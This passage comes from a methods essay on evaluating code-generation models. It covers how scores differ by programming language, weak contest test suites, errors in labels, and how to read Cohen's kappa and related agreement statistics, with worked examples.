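Old compilers may have lowered other scores. The paper's main text lists .NET 8 for C# and Java 21, but its appendix lists Mono (an older system for running C#), Java 8 and Scala 2.11. Programs that use newer language features would not compile on those versions. If the appendix is correct, this could help explain why GPT-OSS-120B scored only 57.3 in C# and 54.1 in Scala.

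Ivanova and colleagues checked their setup by reproducing 17 published Python scores. The differences averaged between three and four points, and 16 of the 17 new scores were lower. Something in the setup, such as the models' settings or the converted tests, apparently lowered the scores slightly. Gaps of two or three points in Multi-LCB therefore deserve little weight.

### Does contamination differ by language?

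A problem statement is the same whatever language the answer is in, so a model that saw the problem in training could benefit in every language. If it also saw a Python solution, it should benefit most in Python. A Python-only study could not detect whether contamination had inflated Python scores more than scores in other languages.

Multi-LCB reports such language-specific contamination in its abstract, but the evidence is weak. Scores fall on newer problems in every language, which the appendix attributes to "systematic factors rather than language-specific issues". The appendix also suggests that newer problems may simply be harder.

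A better test is to compare how far scores drop in each language between the full set of 1,055 problems and the newest ones. Qwen3-235B-Thinking dropped 11.6 points in Python, from 85.6 to 74.0, and 11.1 points in Rust. Qwen3-32B dropped 19.9 points in Python and 11.3 in Rust, but it started from a much lower score in Rust, and the drops are 26 and 22 percent of the starting scores. Neither model's results are clear evidence of extra contamination in Python.

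The comparison between Qwen and GPT-OSS has its own contamination problem. The paper lists August 5, 2025 as the training cutoff for the GPT-OSS models, but that is the day OpenAI released them. Their training data must end earlier, but the listed date doesn't establish that it ends before the test problems appeared.

### Python, C++ and the clock

*CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models may not perform best in the programming language they use by default. When the prompt didn't specify a language, nearly all the models used Python more than 95 percent of the time. The researchers then told several models which language to use, and all of them earned a higher rating in C++ than in Python. Human contestants mostly use C++, which accounted for 201 of the 250 submissions the researchers sampled.

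Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) also found in *Idea First, Code Later* that nearly all the models they compared did better in C++ than in Python on 83 problems from university contests. This was true even when the models received an expert's explanation of the solution, so the gap doesn't arise only because models find better algorithms in C++.

For strong models, these results and Multi-LCB both show higher scores in C++ than in Python, and they differ mainly in the size of the gap. The five highest-scoring models in Multi-LCB all did better in C++, by 1.2 to 2.1 points, although Python had the highest average score across all models.

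Time limits may explain part of that difference. Quan and colleagues submitted programs to Codeforces under its official limits. Multi-LCB allows six seconds per test in every language, whereas three sample problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) have official limits of one, two and three seconds. A generous limit gives slow Python programs more chance to pass. Weak tests have a similar effect. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), a Python-only study, found almost no timeouts and attributed this partly to using only the public tests.

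*Code Generation with Small Language Models* (2025) tested the small model Phi-4 on 280 Codeforces problems. With three attempts, Phi-4 solved 63.6 percent in Python and 61.1 percent in C++. It solved 28 problems only in C++, and the study reports 12 timeouts, 18 wrong answers and 9 crashes among the failed Python submissions. Slow execution therefore caused a substantial share of the Python failures, but less than a third.

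Time limits can't explain every language gap. Rust programs usually run much faster than Python ones, yet OpenReasoning-Nemotron did worst in Rust. The distilled models in OJBench also did better in Python than in C++, the opposite of what a tight time limit would produce. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers could rerun the timed-out Python programs with a longer limit. Any that then passed had failed only because they were slow.

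### Language gaps in repository work

Scores also vary by language when models work on real projects, but the pattern is different. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on fixing 350 GitHub issues. GPT 5.5 fixed 93.0 percent of the issues in Rust, 78.0 percent in Python and 61.9 percent in Go. All eleven models scored lowest on Go. Eight scored highest, or tied for highest, on Rust, which is often a weak language in Multi-LCB.

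These figures don't show that models write Rust better than Python, because each language has different projects and issues. The Rust issues come from seven projects. In *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026), which uses a larger set of Rust issues, the average fix involves 9.8 files, compared with 1.25 in a widely used Python benchmark. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), where models write tests that reproduce reported bugs, the Java projects average about 904,000 lines and the Rust projects 93,000. Multi-LCB avoids this problem by using the same tasks in every language, which is much harder to do with real projects.

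Go results are also weak in a separate collection of issues. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 36.1 percent of 60 Python issues and 15.0 percent of 60 Go issues. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 24.0 to 48.3 and 7.3 to 22.7, don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the Go issues in both collections may be harder.

Rankings of models by language are less certain. In Claw-SWE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 beats GPT 5.5 in Python and loses to it in Rust, but each difference is two issues, and each model ran only once. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) also found that the leader changes with the language. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks in Go, Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and GPT-5.5 the most in Java and Kotlin. When the researchers gave credit for partial solutions, Opus led in Java.

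In Claw-SWE-Bench, every model's Python score is within 5.4 points of its overall score, so Python is a reasonable guide to the total. But it predicts Go results poorly. GPT 5.5 scored 16 points lower in Go than in Python, and Opus 4.7 scored 20 points lower.

Training in one language may also help in others. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes a method of collecting examples to train coding agents. Only three of the 300 issues behind its training examples were in C, yet the success rate rose most in C, from 56.7 percent with a version of the method that lacked its main feature to 68.9 percent with the full method. The test had only 30 C tasks, so the gain amounts to fewer than four tasks per run, and the paper rightly calls its breakdown by language descriptive.

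### What a one-language study can claim

A study of Python contest problems can support a claim such as "model A solved more of these Python problems than model B", but it can't show that A is better at programming overall or that the gap would be similar in Rust. It can also disprove a general claim, since one clear failure in Python shows that a tool doesn't work in every language.

Studying one language is sound if the conclusion concerns only that language. A company that writes all its software in Python doesn't need a Rust score. C++ is a natural choice for studying how well models compete in programming contests, and *ProBench* (2025) uses it as the main language because contestants commonly use it. *ProBench* also examines Java and Python separately, so readers can check how much the choice of language mattered.

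To support a broader claim, a study should add a second language in which the claim could plausibly fail. Testing Qwen and GPT-OSS in Java or C++ would have confirmed Qwen's lead, but testing them in Rust, Go or Ruby would have reversed it. Rust is a good test of whether skill in Python carries over, because its compiler is strict and models have probably seen less Rust than Python code. However, a low Rust score wouldn't show which of those two differences caused it. Ruby handles types and memory more like Python does, so a gap between Python and Ruby scores would point more towards training data.

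The second language should also be one that the tool's users write. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) built 242 tasks, drawn from 61 projects, out of real sessions in which people programmed with AI. Of these tasks, 111 came from projects mainly in TypeScript, 64 from Go projects and 17 from Python projects. They aren't a random sample of AI-assisted programming, but they are a reason to consider TypeScript or Go for a study of coding agents.

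Using the same problems in both languages makes the comparison more precise. Phi-4 solved 35 problems only in Python and 28 only in C++, so its Python lead is (35 − 28)/280, or 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

√(35 + 28 − (35 − 28)²/280) / 280,

which is about 2.8 points. Two separate sets of 280 problems would give a standard error of about 4.1 points. Even with the same problems, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 points in favour of C++ to 8 points in favour of Python. The study therefore found no clear difference between the languages, but it doesn't show that they are equivalent.

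Chance accounts for some of the 63 problems that Phi-4 solved in only Python or only C++, since two sets of attempts in Python would also solve somewhat different problems. Repeating the Python test would show how many.

If the claim extends to other languages and to production code, the researcher needs to vary both the language and the type of code, as in the crossed design for detectors of machine-written code. Adding a second contest language isn't enough, because it varies only the language.

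## When are test results enough, and when are human labels needed?

Test results are enough to tell whether a program gives the right output for the tested inputs within the time and memory limits. They can't show why a program failed, which algorithm a problem calls for, or whether a colleague could read the code. Those questions need human labels, or model labels that someone has compared with human ones.

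Contest corpora contain labels from three sources.

| Source | Example | Question it can answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online judge | "Accepted" | Did the program pass these tests? | Run it again, or add tests |
| Users of the site | "Dynamic programming" | Which methods do contestants associate with this problem? | Have experts tag the problem afresh |
| Researchers | "Wrong algorithm", "readable" | Why did the program fail? How good is the code or explanation? | Have a second person label the same items independently |

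Agreement statistics measure how often separate judges reach the same conclusion, so they apply only to labels from people or models. A test verdict involves no judgment, so researchers check it by repeating the run. For one of its test sets, *Beyond the Verdict* reran every program on the official USA Computing Olympiad tests and kept only those that received their original score. Rerunning guards against faults in the setup but can't reveal a missing test, because every run uses the same tests.

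### How a wrong program passes

Suppose a program for the "Backspace" problem prints YES if s ends with t, and NO otherwise. It gives the right answer in all four example cases, including "ababa" with "ba" (YES) and "ababa" with "bb" (NO). But it also prints NO for "abbc" and "ac", where the correct answer is YES because a person can type a and b, press Backspace in place of the second b, and then type c. A dataset with only the example cases would label this program correct, an error called a false positive.

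Li and colleagues faced this problem when they built CodeContests for AlphaCode. Codeforces doesn't show tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so many demanding tests were unavailable. The researchers made new tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing a number or swapping two letters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output. They also dropped validation and test problems that still had too few tests.

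To measure the effect, they manually examined one passing program for each of 50 problems that a small version of AlphaCode had apparently solved. They did the same for two older benchmarks, APPS and HumanEval.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests, before the changes | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
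| CodeContests, after the changes | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The improvement from 62 to 4 percent is far too large to be due to chance, although the 4 percent is only two programs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 13 percent. The new tests were much less effective at catching slow programs. Borg and colleagues' refactoring experiment used this corpus, so some of the refactorings counted as working may have been wrong or too slow.

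These percentages also depend on how many wrong programs someone tries. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and rejects 90 percent of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 programs are correct, 50 wrong programs also pass, and 9 percent of the passing programs are wrong. If only ten are correct, 99 wrong programs pass, and 91 percent of the passing programs are wrong. AlphaCode generated a million programs per problem for the CodeContests measurement, so wrong programs had many chances to pass. Among human submissions that pass the same tests, a smaller share would probably be wrong.

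Adding tests can cause the opposite error, a false negative, in which a correct program fails. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the CodeContests tests on the solutions that the corpus lists as correct. Of the 122 test problems with Python 3 solutions, 35 had at least one such solution that failed. Some problems allow several right answers while the tests accept only one, and some of the altered inputs break the problem's rules.

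Later versions of the corpus still have gaps. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that test results contradicted the recorded label for about 6,000 submissions in CodeContests+, a version with better tests. They built an AI agent that reads a program and writes an input to break it. Expert programmers inspected 600 randomly chosen tests from the agent and found them all valid.

### How often are official verdicts wrong?

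The largest collection of tests that break apparently correct programs comes from contestants' "hacks" on Codeforces. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) contains 288,617 successful hacks for 5,578 problems. Contestants, who lose points for a failed hack, made just over a million attempts, of which 393,382 (39 percent) succeeded, although the paper gives the success rate as 42.1 percent.

These numbers don't measure how often Codeforces' final verdicts are wrong. During a contest, hackers attack programs that have passed only the pretests, and Codeforces adds successful hacks to the final tests, so a hacked program may end up with the correct verdict. A problem may have no hacks because its tests are excellent or because nobody tried to break its solutions.

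The dataset also lacks many of the longest inputs. Codeforces' data service shortens them, so Hort and Moonen had to discard 104,765 successful hacks. A slow program often exceeds its time limit only on an input of the maximum length, so the dataset is probably weakest at exposing slow programs. It includes the source code of only 2,196 hacked programs, which limits its use for studying the mistakes in them.

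Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, directly measured errors in final verdicts. They used 20,375 C++ programs in CodeNet that AtCoder had accepted, covering 106 problems. Given only each problem's statement and one correct solution, AI coding agents wrote up to 50 test inputs. A program counted as wrong if it failed on a valid input for which independent accepted programs agreed on the answer.

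One agent exposed 589 wrong programs, or 2.9 percent of the sample, and five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4 percent. Both figures are lower bounds, because other tests might expose more. When people reviewed 203 of the findings, they overturned none.

Agreement among accepted programs did not always reliably identify the correct output. Xie and colleagues first used eight accepted programs per problem to determine the expected output. A vote among 80 programs then reversed 125 of 729 findings, 123 of them on a single problem.

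The 589 wrong programs were spread over 74 of the 106 problems. An earlier audit described by Hort and Moonen found wrong accepted programs for 43.1 percent of 939 AtCoder problems. These shares of problems are much higher than 2.9 percent because a single wrong program is enough to count against a problem. For a study that uses accepted programs as examples of correct code, the share of wrong programs matters more. An error rate of 3 or 4 percent would rarely change a comparison between two tools that differ by 20 points, but it could easily change one between tools that differ by two.

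### Tests written by experts

*AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined automatic test generation with expert work. The benchmark has 456 problems from olympiads and university contests, and the researchers collected more than 30,000 human solutions to check its tests. The automatic tests accepted all the correct solutions but rejected only 89.9 percent of the wrong ones. The researchers then recruited 67 competitive programmers to write tests aimed at the remaining wrong solutions, and the final tests rejected every wrong solution in the collection.

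That 100 percent result does not show that the tests would catch every new mistake, because the experts could see these wrong programs when they wrote the tests. Hiding some of the wrong programs from the experts and then running the finished tests on those programs would give a better estimate. Estimates for individual problems would still be uncertain, because some problems may have only 20 wrong solutions. If the tests for a problem caught 20 out of 20 new wrong programs, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

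Wang and colleagues recognised that a small collection of wrong solutions might not be enough. A separate team, whose members had each won at least three gold medals at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, added missing cases and wrote more wrong and slow programs to check the tests. This is a good safeguard, though the paper doesn't report how many new gaps the team found.

### Do two programs that pass the same tests do the same thing?

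Test results cannot fully support some of the labels based on them. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, asked models whether two programs were functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every valid input. For each problem in their dataset, PolyHuman, they took two correct programs and one incorrect program from CodeContests in each of C++, Java and Python, and combined these into 15 pairs. They labelled a pair equivalent if both programs passed all the tests, and non-equivalent if one failed.

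Two programs that pass the tests may still differ on an untested input. They may also both be correct and print different answers, for example when a problem asks for any route through a maze.

The labelling rule could also cause errors in the other direction. PolyHuman treats a program as incorrect even if its only fault is exceeding the time limit. A slow program may compute the same outputs as a fast one, and the two would then be equivalent under the paper's definition.

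To study why models fail, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-o4-mini 900 pairs from 60 problems, three times each, and examined the 81 pairs on which its answer contradicted the label at least twice. Asking the model to reason step by step resolved nine. The researchers attributed 55 of the remaining 72 to the model and 17 to the labels. In four of the 17, the model had found a real difference in behaviour, and in the other 13 the problem had several valid outputs.

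The 17 cases are 1.9 percent of the 900 pairs, but the authors point out that this isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong. They checked only pairs where the model disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any wrong label that the model agreed with. The 1.9 percent is therefore a lower bound for these pairs. Among the 72 pairs they classified, 24 percent had a faulty label, but that is almost certainly too high for the whole dataset, because faulty labels are most likely to turn up among disagreements.

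From the paper's descriptions, all 17 errors appear to be among the 360 pairs labelled equivalent, which puts the lower bound on the error rate for those pairs at 4.7 percent. The model had contradicted the label on 35 of these pairs, so about half of its apparent mistakes on them were defensible answers.

Pairs from the same problem share programs, so one unsuitable problem can produce several faulty labels. The 13 cases with several valid outputs could come from as few as three problems, and another set of 60 problems might give a very different count. To estimate the error rate for the whole dataset, researchers would need to draw problems at random and check their labels whether or not a model disagreed with them.

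Sun and colleagues state that they did not compute Cohen's kappa for their categories. The second author checked every classification, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. Such a check catches mistakes but doesn't show whether someone who hadn't seen the first labels would have chosen the same categories. This matters little for the four real differences, which the researchers confirmed by running the programs. It matters more for the 38 cases they attributed to faulty reasoning, where they had to judge whether the model had jumped to a conclusion, misunderstood the program's behaviour or missed a detail.

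### Replacing the site's tags

Researchers use algorithm tags to identify the kinds of problem a model does poorly on. On Codeforces, anyone with an accepted solution to a problem can edit its tags, even if they copied the solution from published code. Zheng and colleagues, who built LiveCodeBench Pro, found both honest mistakes and deliberate "tag trolling" in the tags. They criticise CodeElo for treating these tags as ground truth in its analysis by topic.

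For LiveCodeBench Pro, a top competitive programmer retagged each of the 584 problems, and at least one other expert checked the result. The paper calls the new tags "as close to ground truth as current human judgment permits". Its account of the tagging doesn't report how often the experts agreed or how many of the site's tags they changed. The main text mentions "triple-blind adjudication" for sorting problems by the kind of thinking they require, but the appendix section it refers to is instead about calculating the models' ratings.

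Experts may have good reasons to disagree about a problem's tags. The solution to "Backspace" is greedy because it makes the best choice at each step and never goes back. It also uses two pointers to mark positions in the two strings, and the problem is plainly about strings. LiveCodeBench Pro classes greedy problems as tests of observation, two-pointer problems as tests of knowledge and string problems as tests of logic. The choice of main tag could therefore affect the paper's finding that models do worst on problems that require observation.

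The experts also labelled the causes of failure in 125 rejected programs by the model o3-mini and 125 by human contestants of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in algorithm logic than the contestants and 25 fewer in implementation logic. It also had 45 more programs that failed the examples given in the problem. Anyone with the programs can verify this last figure by running them. The other two depend on how the experts distinguished errors in the algorithm from errors in its implementation, so a second, independent set of labels would be valuable.

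### Five experts and 92.3 percent agreement

*UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 492 problems that a language model created by altering or combining existing ones. Tests can't show whether a new problem statement is clear and makes sense, so five experienced competitive programmers reviewed 113 of the problems. They judged 111 of these (98.2 percent) valid, and the paper reports 92.3 percent agreement among the reviewers.

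The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the 92.3 percent agreement. The figure could be the share of problems on which all the reviewers agreed or an average over pairs of reviewers. How many problems had more than one reviewer is also unclear. The paper says each problem took 10 to 20 minutes and the whole study took over 30 hours. One review of each problem would take 19 to 38 hours, while five reviews of each would take at least 94. If the stated times are per review, most problems probably had only one reviewer, and the agreement figure probably comes from a smaller set that several people read.

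The 98.2 percent may not hold for the hardest problems. When the researchers examined 115 problems that every model had failed, they removed nine, or 7.8 percent, for ambiguous examples or faulty tests. Failure on a flawed problem does not measure a model's ability, so human review is most useful for problems that every model fails.

The agreement figure also needs a correction for chance, which Cohen's kappa provides. Nearly all the problems were valid, so two reviewers who approved almost everything without reading it would still agree most of the time.

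## What does Cohen's kappa measure?

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two annotators agree than they would by chance. It equals 1 if they give every item the same label, 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and less than 0 if they agree even less often than that. The formula is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Po is the observed agreement, the share of items to which both annotators gave the same label. Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator used each label as often as they actually did, but their choices were unrelated.

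### A worked example

Suppose two annotators read 100 failed contest programs. They label a program "algorithm error" if its method is wrong and "implementation error" if the method is right but the code carries it out badly.

| | Second annotator: algorithm | Second annotator: implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: algorithm | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| First annotator: implementation | 10 | 40 | 50 |
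| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 45 + 40 = 85 of the 100 programs, so Po is 0.85. The first annotator chooses "algorithm error" for 50 percent of the programs and the second for 55 percent. By chance, both would choose it for 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5 percent, and both would choose "implementation error" for 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5 percent. Pe is the sum of these, 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

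Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two annotators achieved, not the percentage of programs on which they agreed. If they would agree on 50 percent of the programs by chance and actually agree on 85 percent, they achieve 35 of the 50 percentage points possible beyond chance, so kappa is 0.70. That doesn't show that the labels are right, since two people can agree on a wrong label.

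### When nearly all the labels are the same

Now suppose most of the programs have algorithm errors. Both annotators choose "algorithm error" for 83 programs and "implementation error" for 2. They disagree on the other 15, where the first annotator chooses "algorithm error" for 7 and the second for 8. Po is still 0.85, but the annotators now use "algorithm error" for 90 and 91 percent of the programs. Pe rises to 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.828, and kappa falls to 0.022 / 0.172, or about 0.13.

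Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, or the prevalence paradox, because kappa falls almost to zero even though the annotators agree just as often as before. The low value does reflect a real weakness in the labels. At least one annotator chose "implementation error" for 17 programs, but both chose it for only 2 of them, so the labels provide very little reliable evidence for studying implementation errors.

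The paradox is most extreme in *BanTMedQA* (2026), which describes a dataset of medical questions in Bangla. Two raters checked pairs of items, and each approved 95 percent of them. They agreed on 90.4 percent, but chance alone would produce 90.5 percent agreement, so kappa was −0.011. Each rater rejected 5 percent of the pairs, but these figures imply that both rejected the same pair only about 0.2 percent of the time, so one rater's rejections did not help predict the other's. The paper sensibly does not claim high agreement beyond chance.

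The same issue affects the UniCode benchmark, whose reviewers judged 111 of 113 problems valid and agreed 92.3 percent of the time. If the 92.3 percent describes pairs of reviewers, and if the two invalid problems are the only ones that both members of a pair rejected, kappa is a little under 0.3.

### Is the paradox kappa's fault?

The statistician Kilem Gwet thinks kappa's low value when one label is much more common is a flaw, and devised a coefficient called AC1 to avoid it. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different Pe. For two labels, Pe is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that received the first label. In the skewed example, p is 0.905, so Pe is 0.172 and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.172) / (1 − 0.172), or about 0.82. In the balanced example, AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa.

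*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, reports Gwet's objection that kappa's estimate of chance agreement (Pe) can approach 1, when it should never exceed 0.5. The idea behind the objection is reasonable, because careful annotators aren't guessing. If 90 percent of the programs really have algorithm errors, it seems unfair to treat most of the annotators' agreement as luck.

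But AC1 can be high even when annotators are guessing. If two people each label a random 90 percent of the programs "algorithm error", they will agree on 82 percent. Kappa is then 0, as it should be for labels that contain no information, while AC1 is 0.78. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarises the objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model instead of giving a better estimate of the same quantity.

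Kappa and AC1 can even move in opposite directions. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compares four AI systems that searched company filings for a type of loan condition. Changing the rule for which documents to count made the labels more balanced, and kappa rose for all six pairs of systems while AC1 fell for all six.

Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues encountered the paradox in software engineering in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023). They looked for app reviews in which a user asks for an explanation, such as why an app forces the screen into portrait mode. To check their labels, they had two annotators read each of 485 reviews.

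| | First label: no request | First label: request |
|---|---|---|
| Second label: no request | 448 | 17 |
| Second label: request | 7 | 13 |

Unterbusch and colleagues report 95 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.495 and an AC1 of 0.945. They conclude that kappa isn't meaningful for such unbalanced labels and rely on AC1 to call the agreement nearly perfect.

The table doesn't support such a favourable reading. At least one annotator saw a request in 37 reviews, but both saw one in only 13. If someone had replaced all the first labels with "no request" without reading any reviews, agreement with the second labels would have risen to 95.9 percent and AC1 to 0.957, while kappa would have dropped to 0. Kappa is the more informative measure here because the study aimed to find the rare reviews that contain a request.

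AC1 is easier to defend if a study separately reports errors on the rare label. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 because some of its datasets consist almost entirely of decisions to include papers or almost entirely of decisions to exclude them. It also counts the relevant papers that each AI model wrongly excluded, which is the serious mistake in that task. For two labels, though, the best solution is to publish the four counts, which fit in a small table and let readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

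### How precise is a kappa value?

Kappa is an estimate from a sample of items, and a different sample would give a different value. Its approximate standard error is

√(Po(1 − Po) / (n(1 − Pe)²)),

where n is the number of items. For the balanced example, this is √(0.85 × 0.15 / (100 × 0.50²)), or about 0.071. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.56 to 0.84.

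With only 15 programs and the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.18, and the interval would run from 0.34 to 1.06. Kappa can't exceed 1, so the upper limit is a sign that the approximation works poorly for so few items. Skewed labels also make kappa less precise, because the formula divides by 1 − Pe, which is small when labels are skewed. In the skewed example, the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.53 even with 100 programs.

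### An error taxonomy checked on 15 programs

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation* (2025), Wei, Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 for labels on contest code. They gave 80 problems from 2024 contests to the AI model DeepSeek-R1, which solved five. Two strong student programmers then used 60 of the 75 failed programs to develop a taxonomy of errors. If a program had several errors, they corrected it until the judge accepted it, then put the suspected errors back one at a time to see which caused it to fail.

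The same two people independently labelled the remaining 15 programs to test the taxonomy. Wei and colleagues call the resulting kappa of 0.86 "excellent reliability" and say it confirms that their procedure is robust.

Fifteen programs are too few to support that. If each program had one label from the detailed list of error types, chance agreement would be low, perhaps 5 to 8 percent, because the most common type that the paper mentions, an incorrect algorithm, makes up 12.4 percent of errors. A kappa of 0.86 would then mean that the annotators agreed on 13 of the 15 programs. One more disagreement would lower it to about 0.79. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the agreement rate is 60 to 98 percent, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.57 to 0.98.

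However, the annotators may have compared errors instead of programs. According to the paper, they assigned each error to a category, and one program could contain several errors. The paper's percentages fit a total of 161 errors in the 75 failed programs, or about two per program, so the 15 programs would have had about 32 errors. One more disagreement would then lower kappa by only about 0.03. But errors in the same program aren't independent, so 32 errors provide less evidence than 32 separate programs would. The annotators also had to find the errors before they could classify them, and the paper doesn't explain how errors that only one of them found were counted.

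The value also describes an earlier version of the taxonomy. The annotators marked errors that fitted no category as "pending", which led the researchers to add six categories after the test. The test also does not show whether other people could apply the scheme, because the two annotators had worked it out together on the previous 60 programs.

### Comparing kappas across studies

Two other studies report kappas for flaws in AI-written code. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classifies the causes of crashes in programs that seven models wrote for CodeNet problems. *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025) covers slow, unreadable or faulty solutions to HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises that don't come from contests.

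| Study | Contest data? | Items labelled by both annotators | Categories | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Yes | 15 programs | Error taxonomy | 0.86 |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Yes | 300 programs | 15 types of runtime error, plus "other" | About 0.62 |
| *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* | No | 296 programs | 5 categories | 0.846 |
| *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* | No | 296 programs | 19 subcategories | 0.735 |

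Nogueira and colleagues' kappa is the lowest in the table and one of the more precise. If chance agreement among their annotators was about 20 percent, the annotators gave the same label to about 70 percent of the programs, and the interval for kappa runs from 0.55 to 0.69. This interval overlaps with the one for the 15 programs, so these figures don't show that Wei and colleagues' annotators were more consistent.

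The tasks also differ in difficulty. A crash may leave only a brief message to explain its cause, and Nogueira and colleagues note that many of their samples were hard to label. In the HumanEval+ study, both annotators could read an AI model's assessment of each program before labelling it, which may have increased their agreement.

### Why more categories change kappa

More categories give annotators more ways to disagree, which lowers Po. They also make two annotators less likely to choose the same label by chance, which lowers Pe. Kappa can therefore rise or fall.

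Suppose the annotators in the balanced example split each of their two labels into two subcategories and use all four about equally often. Pe falls from 0.50 to about 0.25. If they choose different subcategories for 15 of the programs whose label they had agreed on, Po falls to 0.70 and kappa to 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. If they choose the same subcategory whenever they agree on the label, Po stays at 0.85 and kappa rises to 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

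In the HumanEval+ study, kappa fell from 0.846 to 0.735 with the finer labels, so the annotators must have had some trouble distinguishing neighbouring subcategories. For example, "wrong logic" covers programs that get every requirement wrong, while "partially wrong logic" covers programs that get some right. Two people could easily disagree about which of these labels a program should get.

Merging categories can change kappa substantially in real data. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed how two neurologists classified 149 patients' records as certain, probable, possible or doubtful cases of multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43 percent of the patients, which gives a kappa of 0.21. With the same diagnoses, merging "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful" raises kappa to 0.41.

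### What counts as good agreement?

Researchers usually answer this with a set of bands from the same paper. Landis and Koch divided the scale into six ranges so that they could describe the neurologists' results in consistent terms. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that one example. Later authors, including McHugh, proposed stricter bands. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* lists McHugh's bands alongside the originals.

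| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Kappa | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | | |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | | |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 0.21–0.39 | Minimal |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 0.40–0.59 | Weak |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 0.60–0.79 | Moderate |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 0.80–0.90 | Strong |
| | | Above 0.90 | Almost perfect |

The kappa of 0.62 for runtime errors is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and "moderate" on McHugh's. The 0.495 for app reviews is "moderate" on the first scale and "weak" on the second. These labels add no information to the number, and they can hide how uncertain it is. For the 15 contest programs, the interval of 0.57 to 0.98 covers three bands on Landis and Koch's scale and four on McHugh's.

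The bands also don't account for the effects of skewed labels and the number of categories. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* warns against general cut-offs for this reason and doubts that values from different studies are comparable. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, the bands don't apply to AC1 either, so Unterbusch and colleagues had no good basis for calling an AC1 of 0.945 nearly perfect.

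*Modeling Communication Perception in Development Teams Using Monte Carlo Methods* (Herrmann, Obaidi and Klünder, 2025) reports that the software engineering researcher El Emam doubted whether benchmarks from medicine and social science suit assessments of software work. The most useful advice is that the agreement a study needs depends on what the labels are for (University of York guide, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*).

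In the balanced example, the first annotator found algorithm errors in 50 percent of the programs and the second in 55 percent. These estimates are precise enough to show that both kinds of error are common, but not to compare two AI models whose error rates differ by five points, especially if a different person labelled each model's programs.

### When another measure fits better

Cohen's kappa is designed for two annotators who each assign every item exactly one label from an unordered set. Many studies of code don't meet these conditions.

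| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| The labels have an order, such as scores from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more annotators label every item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Some annotators skipped some items | Krippendorff's alpha |
| An item can have several labels | A separate kappa for each label, or the Jaccard index |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two scores are close but not identical. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, scores one point apart get 1 − (1/4)² = 0.94 of full credit, and scores four points apart get none. Weighted kappa would have suited the DePro study, in which two programmers scored from 1 to 5 how closely the AI's debugging resembled a person's. For the 149 patients, quadratic weights raise kappa from 0.21 to 0.52 because most of the neurologists' disagreements were one level apart. A paper that reports weighted kappa should therefore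 name the weights.

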